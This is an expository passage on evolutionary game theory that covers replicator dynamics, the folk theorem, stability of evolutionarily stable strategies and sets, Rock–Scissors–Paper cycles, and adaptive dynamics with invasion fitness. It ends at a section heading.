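For the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), where x is the share of stag hunters. The direction of change reverses at x = 3/4, the invasion barrier from the previous section.

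These results hardly depend on the details of reproduction. With only two strategies, any rule under which the better one gains moves the population in the same direction. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out that with three strategies the payoffs no longer determine the direction, so it also depends on the rule for changing shares.

### The folk theorem

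A rest point is a state in which no share changes. Under the replicator equation, this happens when all the types that are present earn the same. The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory connects rest points with Nash equilibria. Hofbauer and Sigmund state it in four parts, and refer to proofs that Immanuel Bomze published in 1986 and John Nachbar in 1990:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
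2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a population that contains every strategy converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. (Stable means that a population that starts close enough stays close, whether or not it returns.)

Part 1 holds because no strategy in use at a Nash equilibrium can earn less than another. All types present therefore earn the average, and their shares stay constant. The converse fails because a rest point requires equal payoffs only among the types present. A population of Doves alone is a rest point of Hawk–Dove, but a Hawk would earn 2 there while each Dove earns 1.

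For part 2, a strict equilibrium is always a single pure strategy. Suppose it earns at least g more than any other strategy when everyone uses it. Payoffs change continuously with the strategies' shares, so in nearby states it still earns at least g/2 more than each rival. Each rival's share then shrinks exponentially relative to the equilibrium strategy's share. The converse is false because the even mixture in Hawk–Dove is asymptotically stable but not strict.

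To see why part 3 holds, suppose that the population converges to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. In that state and close to it, some strategy would earn more than the average by at least some fixed amount. Once the population was close, that strategy's share would grow exponentially forever, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The converse fails for the small table in the opening section, where S1 earns 2 against itself and every other payoff is 1. A population of S2 is a Nash equilibrium, but if x is the share of S1, then dx/dt = x²(1 − x), so any population containing both strategies moves toward S1. This can be slow. If S1 starts at 1%, it takes about 103 units of time to reach 50%.

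Part 4 follows from similar reasoning. At a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some absent strategy would earn more than the average. If a few individuals start using it, its share grows exponentially until the population has moved away, so the rest point is unstable. The stag hunt is a counterexample to the converse. With 3/4 stag hunters, everyone earns 3 and no alternative earns more, but any small disturbance to that share sends the population to all stag hunters or none.

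Hofbauer and Sigmund also use the equation to prove that every game with a finite payoff table has a Nash equilibrium. They add a small inflow of every type, which keeps all types present. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a rest point where no strategy's payoff exceeds the average by more than a small multiple of the inflow rate. As the inflow shrinks to zero, these rest points approach a state where no strategy's payoff exceeds the average, which is a Nash equilibrium.

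Part 3 of the folk theorem applies only if the population converges. Part 2 applies only to pure strategies, so the mixed ESS in Hawk–Dove needs a different argument.

### Why an ESS attracts nearby populations

Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS is asymptotically stable if it meets a mild extra condition they called regularity. Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980) and Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund's *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1979) removed that condition, using the same function in their proofs.

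Let the ESS play strategy i with probability p_i, and consider the product

P = x_1^p_1 · x_2^p_2 · ... · x_n^p_n.

P reaches its maximum only when the population shares equal the ESS probabilities. In Hawk–Dove, for example, P is the square root of x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. If P rises whenever the population is near the ESS but not at it, a population that starts close enough must converge to the ESS.

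The growth rate of P is the sum of the types' growth rates, each multiplied by its p_i. The replicator equation turns this sum into

p·Ax − x·Ax,

which is what the ESS would earn in the current population minus what the population earns on average.

This difference is positive near an ESS. Any state close to the ESS has the same shares as a population of ESS players with a few mutants of some kind. When the mutants' share is below the invasion barrier, the ESS players earn more than the mutants, and therefore more than the population average. The same barrier works against every mutant strategy, taken one at a time, so this holds for all states close enough to the ESS. P therefore rises, and the population converges to the ESS.

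In Hawk–Dove, the difference is 2·(x − 1/2)², the expression that measured the residents' advantage over a mutant in the previous section. It is positive everywhere except at the ESS. In any game with an ESS that uses every strategy, the difference is likewise positive everywhere except at that ESS. Every population that contains all the strategies therefore converges to it, and the game has no other ESS.

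### A stable state that is not an ESS

The converse is false. The following game is Zeeman's example:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 earns | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 earns | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each strategy makes up a third of the population, all three earn 2/3. The even mixture is not an ESS, because it averages −4/3 against an opponent who always plays 1, while strategy 1 earns 0 against itself. If every resident randomised evenly among the three, mutants that always play 1 would take over.

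Suppose instead that a third of the population always plays strategy 1, a third strategy 2 and a third strategy 3. Some extra type 1 players arrive. They do well at first, but they hurt type 2 more than type 3, so type 3 becomes more common. Type 1 loses 4 whenever it meets type 3, so its share falls again. Type 2 earns 5 against type 3 and recovers. The population spirals back toward equal shares, and after one full cycle only about 1% of a small disturbance remains.

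The two populations respond in opposite ways to the same newcomer. The ESS conditions are strict enough to cover both cases. Ross Cressman proved in 1990 that a strategy is an ESS exactly when the population's average behaviour returns to it whatever pure or mixed types make up the population, as long as some mix of those types can produce it.

Zeeman's game also has an ESS, strategy 1 alone, since both other strategies lose against it. So some populations that start with all three types end up with equal shares of each, while others end up with only type 1. This could not happen if the even mixture were an ESS.

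Taylor and Jonker had found a similar example and concluded that asymptotic stability is the right standard for types that do not share their gains. They still expected biologists to keep using the ESS. It is easier to check, it requires no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth, and the two standards agree for games with two strategies.

### Rock–Scissors–Paper

Part 3 of the folk theorem leaves open what happens when a population does not converge. Rock–Scissors–Paper is the simplest game in which this matters. Let a win bring w, a loss −l and a draw 0:

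| | against Rock | against Scissors | against Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | w | −l |
| Scissors earns | −l | 0 | w |
| Paper earns | w | −l | 0 |

Equal shares are the only Nash equilibrium. To find out whether the population approaches it, consider the product of the three shares, V, which is largest at the equilibrium and zero if any type is missing. Adding up the three growth rates shows that V grows at the rate

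(w − l)·(1 − 3s),

where s is the sum of the products of each pair of shares. The second factor is zero at equal shares and positive everywhere else, so the sign of w − l decides the outcome:

- If wins outweigh losses, V rises and the population spirals in to the equilibrium.
- If wins and losses are equal, V never changes and the population follows a closed orbit.
- If losses outweigh wins, V falls and the population spirals out toward the edge, where one type or another is nearly extinct.

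Zeeman proved a criterion that also covers games whose three wins and three losses differ in size. With draws set to zero, the population spirals in toward the equilibrium if the product of the three wins exceeds the product of the three losses. It follows closed orbits if the products are equal, and spirals out if the product of the losses is larger. Equivalently, the equilibrium attracts the population if everyone earns more there than in a draw.

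In the ordinary game, a win brings 1 and a loss −1. If the population starts with 80% Rock and 10% each of Paper and Scissors, V is 0.008 and stays constant. Paper spreads at the expense of Rock, then Scissors at the expense of Paper, then Rock again, and each share swings between about 3.4% and 80% forever. A disturbance moves the population to a different orbit, and it does not return to the original one.

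The ordinary game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) generalises the closed orbits to other symmetric zero-sum games, in which the replicator equation reduces to a system of linked oscillators. Such a system keeps returning close to its earlier states.

Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate the outward spiral with a win of 0.55 and a loss of 1. The equilibrium still exists, but the population moves away from it and is nearly all Rock for a while, then nearly all Paper, then nearly all Scissors. Scissors declines at rate 1 while Rock is common and grows back at a rate of only 0.55 when Paper takes over, so its recovery takes about 1.8 times as long as its decline. Each phase therefore lasts about 1.8 times as long as the one before, and about 400 times as long as the one ten phases earlier. In any finite population, one type would soon fall below a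 single individual and die out. If that type were Scissors, Paper would take over permanently.

No game with three strategies has an isolated cycle that draws in the populations around it. Taylor and Jonker had argued that in a game with one adjustable payoff, the population would settle into a small cycle of this kind around the equilibrium once the equilibrium became unstable. Zeeman showed that their game satisfies his criterion, so it has closed orbits at exactly one value of the payoff and an outward spiral just beyond it.

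These results also depend on continuous reproduction. If generations are separate, the population moves in jumps and can overshoot. Taylor and Jonker found that even an ESS may then fail to attract it. For example, if a win brings 2 and a loss −1, the even mixture is an ESS. Under the offspring rule from the opening section, the population returns to this mixture after a small disturbance only if the baseline F is above 2. With a baseline of 1.5 offspring, the jumps are so large that the population spirals away. With three strategies, the baseline can therefore affect stability as well as the speed of change.

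### When averages still match the equilibrium

On the closed orbits of the ordinary game, each strategy's share averages exactly one third over a full cycle. More generally, if no share ever falls below some fixed positive level and only one equilibrium uses every strategy, the long-run average of the shares equals that equilibrium.

This is because a type's average growth rate over a period T is the change in the logarithm of its share divided by T. The logarithm stays within fixed limits, so this average tends to zero as T increases. A type's growth rate is its payoff minus the population's average payoff, so in the long run all types must earn the same payoff on average over time. Payoffs in these games are weighted sums of the shares, so a type's average payoff over time is also its payoff at the average state. All types therefore earn the same at the average state, so it is the equilibrium.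 The argument does not apply to games such as road traffic, where payoffs are not weighted sums.

Sigmund therefore notes that an equilibrium can be unstable and physically unattainable and still equal the averages over time. One example is the hypercycle, a model of early evolution in which several kinds of molecule form a ring and each helps the next to copy itself. With five or more kinds, the equilibrium is unstable, and in simulations the concentrations oscillate. But no kind dies out, so the average concentrations over time still match the equilibrium, although a single sample could differ greatly from it.

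The outward spiral in Rock–Scissors–Paper fails the condition because the shares come ever closer to zero. The length of each phase grows in proportion to the total time before it, so each new phase pulls the running average away again and the average never converges.

### Competing species and chaos

Ecologists had studied nearly the same mathematics since the 1920s. In a Lotka–Volterra model, each species' growth rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers of all the species. Hofbauer showed in 1981 that a replicator equation with n strategies is equivalent to a Lotka–Volterra model with n − 1 species. The trick is to measure every share relative to the last one, y_i = x_i/x_n. The population average then cancels, and apart from a change of speed, y_i grows at the rate

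(a_in − a_nn) + the sum of (a_ij − a_nj)·y_j over the other strategies j.

In ordinary Rock–Scissors–Paper, let y_1 and y_2 be the amounts of Rock and Paper per unit of Scissors. Their growth rates are 1 + y_1 − 2y_2 and −1 + 2y_1 − y_2. Rock behaves like prey that multiplies on its own, and Paper behaves like a predator that dies out without Rock.

This equivalence let game theorists borrow results from ecology. Three-strategy games have no isolated cycles because two-species Lotka–Volterra models have none. In 1980, Zeeman wrote that he did not know whether games could produce strange attractors, the intricate sets on which chaotic systems move. That same year, Arneodo, Coullet and Tresser found them in simulations of three-species models, which are equivalent to four-strategy games. In a chaotic population, tiny differences in the starting shares grow until a forecast becomes useless,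 even though the model contains no randomness.

The comparison with ecology also shows how much depends on the background growth rate being the same for all types. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, examine what happens when it differs. In one of their examples, the interactions form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Effect on growth rate | per cooperator | per defector |
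|---|---|---|
| of a cooperator | −3 | −5 |
| of a defector | 1 | −4 |

All but one of the entries in the payoff table are negative because crowding slows growth. If both types have a background growth rate of 1, defectors on their own settle at a density of 1/4. Rare cooperators then grow at 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 and die out, as the replicator equation predicts. But if cooperators have a background rate of 1.5, they grow at 1.5 − 5/4 = +1/4 when rare, and the population ends up with about 18% cooperators under the same payoff table.

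In such cases an equation in the shares alone cannot describe how they change, because the change also depends on the total size of the population. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that this restricts the replicator equation so much that the field should reconsider its broad predictions and even its terminology. The objection is strongest for microbes or cancer cells, whose types may well differ in how fast they divide apart from any interaction, and weaker for animals whose types differ only in how they fight.

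### Two populations

If two roles, such as buyer and seller or owner and intruder, belong to separate populations with shares x and y, then each type's growth depends on the other population:

dx_i/dt = x_i·[(Ay)_i − x·Ay]

dy_j/dt = y_j·[(Bx)_j − y·Bx].

Here A is the payoff matrix for the x population and B for the y population. In each matrix, the rows are the population's own strategies and the columns are the opponent's.

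Separating the roles changes the outcome of Hawk–Dove. Let x be the share of Hawks among owners and y the share among intruders. With a prize of 2 and an injury of 4,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The state with half Hawks in each population is still a rest point, but it is no longer stable. If slightly more than half of the owners are Hawks, Hawks decline among the intruders, which further increases the advantage of being a Hawk for owners. Whichever population starts with the larger share of Hawks ends up all Hawk, and the other ends up all Dove. These two outcomes are the ownership conventions from the previous section, and both are strict equilibria.

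Hofbauer and Sigmund report the general result that a rest point of the two-population equation is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. The reason is easiest to see with two strategies in each role. Dividing both equations by x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) changes the speed of the movement but not its path. After the division, the rate of change of x depends only on y, and that of y depends only on x. Such a flow can stretch a small patch of starting states but cannot change its area, so it cannot shrink the patch to a single point, as an asymptotically stable mixture would require.

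When each role has its own population, populations that start near a mixed equilibrium can at best stay near it. Sigmund uses the game Odd or Even as an example. Two players each hold up one or two fingers, and one wins a dollar from the other if the total is odd and loses a dollar if it is even. If x and y are the shares of the two populations that hold up one finger, the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) stays constant, so the populations circle the 50–50 mixture forever without getting closer to it.

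These closed orbits depend on the exact form of the equation. Maynard Smith preferred a version that divides each type's growth by the average payoff of its population, which requires payoffs to be positive. With one population, this changes only the speed. With two, it changes the speed of each population by a different amount, and in games like Odd or Even this turns the closed orbits into spirals toward the equilibrium.

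## Neutral stability and evolutionarily stable sets (1982–2001)

Retaliator, from the 1973 contests, is not an ESS, but only because Mouse ties with it. Such ties are hard to avoid in games with several moves. A strategy must specify what to do in every situation, including those that never come up while everyone follows it. Retaliators never start biting each other, so their response to a bite goes unused. A mutant with a different response counts as a different strategy, but it behaves like a Retaliator and earns the same until somebody bites. A strategy with an unused instruction is therefore not an ESS, because an ESS must earn strictly more against a tying mutant than the mutant earns against itself. As a result, sequential games typically have no ESS.

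### Weakening one inequality

In 1982 Maynard Smith defined a less demanding standard. In the earlier notation, where E(J, I) is what J earns against I, a strategy I is neutrally stable if two conditions hold for every other strategy J:

1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I).
2. If E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) ≥ E(J, J).

The ESS definition has > in place of the last ≥. An ESS drives out rare mutants, while a neutrally stable strategy only ensures that they earn no more than the residents. Retaliator is neutrally stable against the other four strategies of 1973, since it and Mouse both earn 29 against a Mouse.

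Sandholm applies the definition to Rock–Scissors–Paper. In the ordinary game, the even mixture is neutrally stable but not an ESS, because it only ties with mutants. If losses outweigh wins, the mixture loses on average to a mutant that always plays Rock, while two such mutants draw. The mixture is therefore not neutrally stable, and since it is the only equilibrium, the game has no neutrally stable strategy. If all payoffs in a game are equal, every strategy is neutrally stable.

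### Stability without return

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts close enough to a neutrally stable strategy stays close, a property called Lyapunov stability. The proof uses the product P from the previous section, which is largest at that strategy. Near an ESS, P rises until the population has returned. Near a neutrally stable strategy, P cannot fall, so the population cannot move far away. But P may stay constant, in which case the population does not return, as in the closed orbits of ordinary Rock–Scissors–Paper.

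Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, point out that this guarantee depends on individuals meeting in pairs. They show by example that even an ESS can fail to be Lyapunov stable in a more general setting, and they propose stricter conditions for such cases.

A population that stays close to its original state after one disturbance may also move far from it after a long series of them. The replicator equation leaves out chance, but in a finite population the shares of equally successful types drift randomly. Suppose that one individual at a time dies and the offspring of a randomly chosen individual takes its place. The number of copies of a neutral mutant is then equally likely to rise or fall by one. A single mutant therefore has a 1/k chance of reaching k copies before it dies out, so in a population of 90 it has a 1 in 90 chance of replacing everyone.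 Most neutral mutants disappear, but if they keep arising, one of them will eventually become common.

### Evolutionarily stable sets

Whether drift matters depends on where it can lead. In *On evolutionarily stable sets* (1985), Bernhard Thomas proposed testing a whole set of equilibria at once. An evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, is a closed set of Nash equilibria (one that includes its boundary) in which every member I meets a condition against every strategy J outside the set. If J earns as much against I as I earns against itself, then I must earn strictly more against J than J earns against itself. Members may tie with one another, and each is neutrally stable. An ES set with a single member is an ESS.

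The main theorem is that every ES set is asymptotically stable as a set. A population that starts near it stays near it and returns to it, though not necessarily to the state it came from. The argument again uses P, which, for a member of the set close to the population's current state, rises as long as the population is outside the set. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that if the set contains a state in which every strategy is present, all populations that contain every strategy converge to the set.

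Hawk–Dove with two kinds of Dove shows how drift can be harmless. Let the prize be 2 and the injury 4, as before, and let some Doves be brown and others grey, with identical behaviour. In every state with 50% Hawks, all three types earn 0.5. None of these states is an ESS, because changing the mix of colours does not affect payoffs, but together they form an ES set. Against a mutant that escalates with probability q, members of the set again have an advantage of 2·(q − 1/2)². This is zero only if q is 1/2, when the mutant also belongs to the set.

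Because brown and grey Doves always earn the same payoff, the replicator equation keeps their ratio constant. A population that starts with 10% Hawks, 60% brown Doves and 30% grey Doves ends up with 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%. If an accident then kills half of the grey Doves, the share of Hawks jumps to 54.5%. It returns to 50%, but brown Doves now make up 40% of the population and grey Doves 10%. Chance may eventually eliminate one colour, but the amount of fighting stays the same.

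In *Evolutionarily Stable Sets*, Balkenborg and Schlag (2000) showed that Thomas's evolutionarily stable (ES) sets can be defined by comparing payoffs alone, and that a game has only finitely many of them. Some games have none, such as Rock–Scissors–Paper when losses outweigh wins. A game in which both players always receive the same payoff has at least one, because the strategies that earn the most against themselves form an ES set.

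An asymptotically stable set of rest points need not be an ES set, so the converse of the main theorem is false in general. The even mixture in Zeeman's game attracts nearby populations, but no ES set contains it because it is not neutrally stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the two kinds of set coincide in games with two roles, such as owner and intruder, if chance assigns the roles within one population.

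### When drift lets defectors in

The best-known case of harmful drift involves tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies submitted by game theorists.

Suppose that a game lasts ten rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The totals are:

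| | against tit-for-tat | against an unconditional cooperator | against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator earns | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector earns | 14 | 50 | 10 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a defector gains 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Its total of 14 is far below the residents' 30. Unconditional cooperators also earn 30, because nobody gives tit-for-tat a reason to retaliate, so their share c can drift. A rare defector then earns

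14·(1 − c) + 50·c = 14 + 36c,

which exceeds 30 once c is greater than 16/36, or 4/9. Unconditional cooperators never have an advantage over tit-for-tat here, but they can make the population vulnerable to defectors.

The mixtures of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation are equilibria when c is at most 4/9. They do not form an ES set, because a mixture with slightly more cooperators ties with the equilibrium at c = 4/9 but lies outside the set. By contrast, the ES set in the example with two colours of Dove includes every state that drift alone can reach.

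Defectors that can invade do not necessarily take over. Whenever defectors are present, tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional cooperation, so the unconditional cooperators they exploit become scarcer. The replicator equation for this table has an exact solution, which shows that a small group of defectors takes over only if c is above 8/9. If c is between 4/9 and 8/9, the defectors spread and then die out. For example, if 60% of the population are unconditional cooperators, the defectors' share peaks at about 21%. Once the defectors are gone, only about 26% of the population cooperate unconditionally, and new defectors cannot invade.

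Frequent small invasions by defectors can therefore protect a tit-for-tat population by removing unconditional cooperators before they become too common. If defectors appear rarely, c has more time to drift past 8/9.

Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in this example only because the table omits a mutant that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. If the players can count the rounds, this mutant earns 32 against tit-for-tat. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the usual remedy, which is to make the length of the game uncertain. If another round follows with probability 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and every entry in the table stays the same.

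With that change, tit-for-tat is neutrally stable against all possible strategies. Tit-for-tat earns 30 points against itself, and a mutant can earn that many against it only by always cooperating, in which case tit-for-tat also earns 30. Two such mutants cannot average more than 30 against each other, because no pair of moves gives two players more than 6 points in total.

### Entrants who are content with their choice

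Some economists questioned whether a stable strategy should have to withstand every possible mutant. In an economy, a new strategy may come from a firm or small group experimenting deliberately. Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, therefore considered only entrants whose strategy is a best reply to the population after they have joined. Swinkels looked for sets of Nash equilibria that small groups of such entrants cannot lead the population out of.

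This restriction excludes some mutants that break the ESS conditions. Players who always choose Rock can enter an evenly mixed Rock–Scissors–Paper population, but Paper then becomes the best reply, so the entrants are not playing a best reply. No other small group of entrants plays a best reply either, so the even mixture passes the test.

However, the mixture passes for the same reason when losses outweigh wins, even though the population then moves away from it under the replicator equation. Swinkels's condition therefore suits populations whose entrants foresee the effects of their own arrival. It does not ensure stability when unprofitable mutants also appear and selection acts on whatever strategies are present.

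It does not rescue tit-for-tat either. Unconditional cooperators are satisfied entrants as long as their share stays at or below 4/9. At exactly 4/9, a small group of defectors earns as much as the residents do in games against residents. Against a defector, another defector earns 10, tit-for-tat 9 and an unconditional cooperator 0, so the defectors are satisfied too. Both steps out of the set are therefore best replies.

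Swinkels's sets have other advantages, such as not depending on whether a model lists equivalent strategies separately. They are also compatible with the older approach, since Balkenborg and Schlag proved that ES sets meet Swinkels's condition in two-player games with finite payoff tables.

### Indirect invasion

In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant spreads by chance and gives an advantage to another mutant that could not have invaded by itself. For example, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players, which then allows defectors to invade. In the 1973 contests, Mice can likewise spread among Retaliators and allow Prober-Retaliators to invade.

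A stepping stone can also lead to more cooperation. Suppose that everyone hunts hare in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Before the hunt, each player shows one of two signals, which have no meaning and do not affect payoffs. If all residents show signal A, a mutant can show B and hunt stag only with partners who also show B. It earns 3 against residents, the same as they earn against each other, and 4 against other mutants, so it spreads. The economist Arthur Robson called this the secret handshake.

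The trick fails if the residents show both signals at random, because a mutant then sometimes mistakes a hare hunter for another mutant and earns 0. But the residents ignore the signals, so selection does not keep both in use. Once drift has eliminated one signal, mutants can use it to recognise each other.

Matthijs van Veelen's *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) distinguishes neutrally stable strategies by whether their neutral mutants can enable a harmful mutant to invade. A strategy that resists such indirect invasions forms an asymptotically stable set together with all the strategies that neutral steps can reach from it. Each state with 50% Hawks in the example with two colours of Dove resists them, but tit-for-tat does not.

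*In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that if a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is likely enough to continue after each round, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage. An earlier version, *In and out of equilibrium*, reports that these indirect invasions generally lead both toward more cooperation and toward less. The proof does not show how often mutation produces them, but in the simulations populations typically moved from one equilibrium to another through a series of indirect invasions.

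Complexity costs break the ties, but they work against tit-for-tat, which has to keep track of its opponent's last move. Even a tiny cost for doing so gives unconditional cooperators an advantage in a tit-for-tat population, so they no longer need drift to spread. Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, found that with small complexity costs, unconditional defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy with a single invasion barrier that holds against all mutants. If the costs are low enough, however, mutants that are almost neutral can still spread by drift and make it possible for the population to leave full defection.

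### Is neutral stability too weak?

Critics can object that neutral stability permits very different outcomes. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, some of which always cooperate with copies of themselves while others never do. A biologist who knows only that a strategy is neutrally stable can therefore say little about how much cooperation to expect or how long it will last.

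Defenders of neutral stability can reply that often no strategy meets a stronger standard. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reviews proofs that the game has no ESS and no strategy that is robust against indirect invasion. Neutral stability at least excludes strategies that a single rare mutant can exploit, such as unconditional cooperation.

The reply justifies using neutral stability to find where a population may pause, but not to predict where it will stay. If no strategy passes a stronger test, we can predict that the population will keep moving. ES sets give a firmer prediction where they exist. Otherwise, it is useful to study how long a population stays near each equilibrium and which mutants move it away, both of which depend on population size and mutation as well as payoffs.

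Simulations can estimate them, but the estimates also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulated populations of 20 players who imitate one another. When the players could use only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, the population spent much of its time in mixtures of the first two, until drift made unconditional cooperators common enough for defectors to spread. Average cooperation was somewhat lower when García and Traulsen included every deterministic strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. Limiting the model to three strategies had inflated cooperation, partly because two of them cooperate from the start.

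## Invasion fitness and the evolution of continuous traits (1981–1998)

Many traits, such as body size or the effort an animal puts into hunting, vary by degree. Most mutants differ only slightly from their parents, so such a trait usually evolves by small steps. In 1981 Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro found that a trait value can resist every mutant once everyone has it, even though populations that start close to it evolve away from it. Eshel developed the point in a 1983 paper.

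Suppose that individuals work together in random pairs. Someone who puts in effort y with a partner who puts in x earns

1.5·x·y − y²/2 − y/2.

The first term is the gain from joint work and the other two are the cost of effort. The best reply to a partner's effort x is 1.5x − 0.5. If everyone puts in 1, the best reply is also 1 and any other effort earns less, so an effort of 1 is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. But if everyone puts in 1.1, the best reply is 1.15, so mutants that work a little harder spread and the population moves further from 1. If everyone puts in 0.9, the best reply is 0.85, and effort declines toward zero. A population at exactly 1 would stay there, but no other population could reach it by small steps. Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund called such strategies "Garden of Eden" configurations, a name *The dynamical theory of coevolution* (Dieckmann and Law, 1996) mentions.

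The population does not return to the ESS because the best reply changes by more than the partner's effort does. If the payoffs instead made the best reply to a partner's effort x equal to x/4 + 3/4, an effort of 1 would still be an ESS, but the best reply to 1.1 would be 1.025, so the population would return to 1.

Eshel and Motro proposed a condition that separates the two cases. When a population's trait value is close to the ESS, selection must favour mutants whose value is slightly closer to it. Biologists now call a strategy that meets this condition convergence stable, and an ESS that meets it continuously stable.

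The distinction did not come up in the games of the earlier sections because their payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy. An animal that escalates 30% of the time earns 30% of Hawk's payoff plus 70% of Dove's. Day and Taylor prove in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games* (2003) that resisting invasion and being convergence stable are equivalent in all such games. In the joint project, a strategy can have one property without the other because each extra unit of effort subtracts more from the player's payoff than the one before.

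### Invasion fitness

To find out which mutants can spread, we need a measure of success that also works outside payoff tables, for example when animals compete for food. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, proposed the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant. If the residents have trait value x and the mutants y, the mutant's invasion fitness is

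s_x(y) = the limit of (1/t)·ln[N(t)/N(0)] as t grows,

where N(t) is the number of mutants at time t in the environment that the residents have set. That environment includes everything that affects growth, such as food, predators, weather and the residents themselves. If s_x(y) is positive, the mutants can spread. If it is negative, they die out.

In a constant environment where all mutants are alike, invasion fitness is the birth rate minus the death rate per individual. If mutants differ in age or size, it is their growth rate once the proportions of ages and sizes have stabilised. In a fluctuating environment, it is the average of logarithmic growth over time, which matters for the later section on shared shocks.

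The definition has three requirements:

- *The mutants are rare.* They then have a negligible effect on the environment, so their numbers grow or shrink exponentially.
- *The residents have reached their attractor.* An attractor is the long-run pattern that their numbers settle into, which may be a steady size, a regular cycle or even chaotic fluctuation. Without one, the mutants' environment would have no stable long-run average.
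- *Ecological change is much faster than mutation.* The population then settles after one invasion before the next mutant appears.

Since the resident population neither grows nor declines in the long run, s_x(x) is zero for every x. Its fitness stays at zero even as its traits improve, because the environment changes with them. Metz and colleagues note that evolution does not maximise fitness in general, although it does optimise some quantity in special cases. For example, if a single food resource limits a stable population, and more food means more offspring, a mutant that can persist on less food than the residents can always invade.

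Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation*, use a model of competition that makes invasion fitness easy to calculate. Think of birds whose beak size determines which seeds they can eat. Let x be the difference from the beak size that suits the most common seeds. The seeds can support K(x) = 1 − x² birds with beak size x, in units of, say, 100,000. Birds with different beaks compete less, by a factor

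c(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2w²)),

where w measures how far competition extends. Residents with beak size x settle at K(x), and a rare mutant with beak size y then grows at the rate

s_x(y) = 1 − c(x, y)·K(x)/K(y).

Let w be 0.5. If the residents have a beak size of 0.5, a mutant population with a beak size of 0.4 grows at about 12% per unit of time. If the residents have a beak size of 0.4, a rare population with a beak size of 0.5 declines at about 10%. The mutant can therefore invade, and the old type cannot reinvade.

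### The selection gradient

For a mutant very similar to the residents, invasion fitness is approximately

s_x(y) ≈ D(x)·(y − x).

The selection gradient, D(x), is the slope of s_x(y) with respect to y at y = x. If it is positive, only mutants with larger trait values can invade, and if it is negative, only those with smaller values can. For the birds, D(x) = −2x/(1 − x²), so selection always pushes beak size toward zero.

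Swapping the two types reverses the sign of y − x, so if the mutant can invade the resident, the resident cannot invade the mutant. Models of adaptive dynamics, as the study of evolution by such steps became known, usually assume that the mutant then takes over. Dieckmann and Law describe a proof for Lotka–Volterra models, which include the bird model, that a sufficiently similar mutant either dies out or replaces the residents as long as the gradient is not zero.

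Evolution therefore follows the gradient until it reaches a singular strategy, where the gradient is zero. The birds have one at x = 0. The linear approximation fails near a singular strategy, and two similar types there may be able to invade each other.

### Pairwise invasibility plots

A pairwise invasibility plot shows the sign of s_x(y) for every combination of resident and mutant. Residents are on the horizontal axis and mutants on the vertical one. Here is a coarse version for the birds, with + where the mutant can invade, − where it cannot, and 0 where the two are identical:

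| Mutant's beak size | resident −0.4 | resident −0.2 | resident 0 | resident 0.2 | resident 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | + | + | + | − | − |
| 0.4 | + | + | + | − | 0 |
| 0.2 | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| −0.2 | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| −0.4 | 0 | − | + | + | + |
| −0.6 | − | − | + | + | + |

Each resident's column shows which mutants can invade it. If mutations are small, only the cells next to the 0 matter. For residents at 0.4, the cell below the 0 has a plus and the cell above it has a minus, so beak size decreases. At −0.4 the signs are reversed and beak size increases. The population therefore evolves toward zero from either side.

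Every entry in the column for resident 0 is a plus, except the one for the resident itself. Selection has therefore led the population to the one beak size that both smaller-beaked and larger-beaked mutants can invade.

The plot also shows which types can coexist. Birds with −0.2 and birds with 0.2 can each invade a resident population of the other, so neither type can eliminate the other. But birds with 0.2 can invade residents with 0.4 and not the reverse, so the 0.2 type replaces the 0.4 type.

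### Classifying singular strategies

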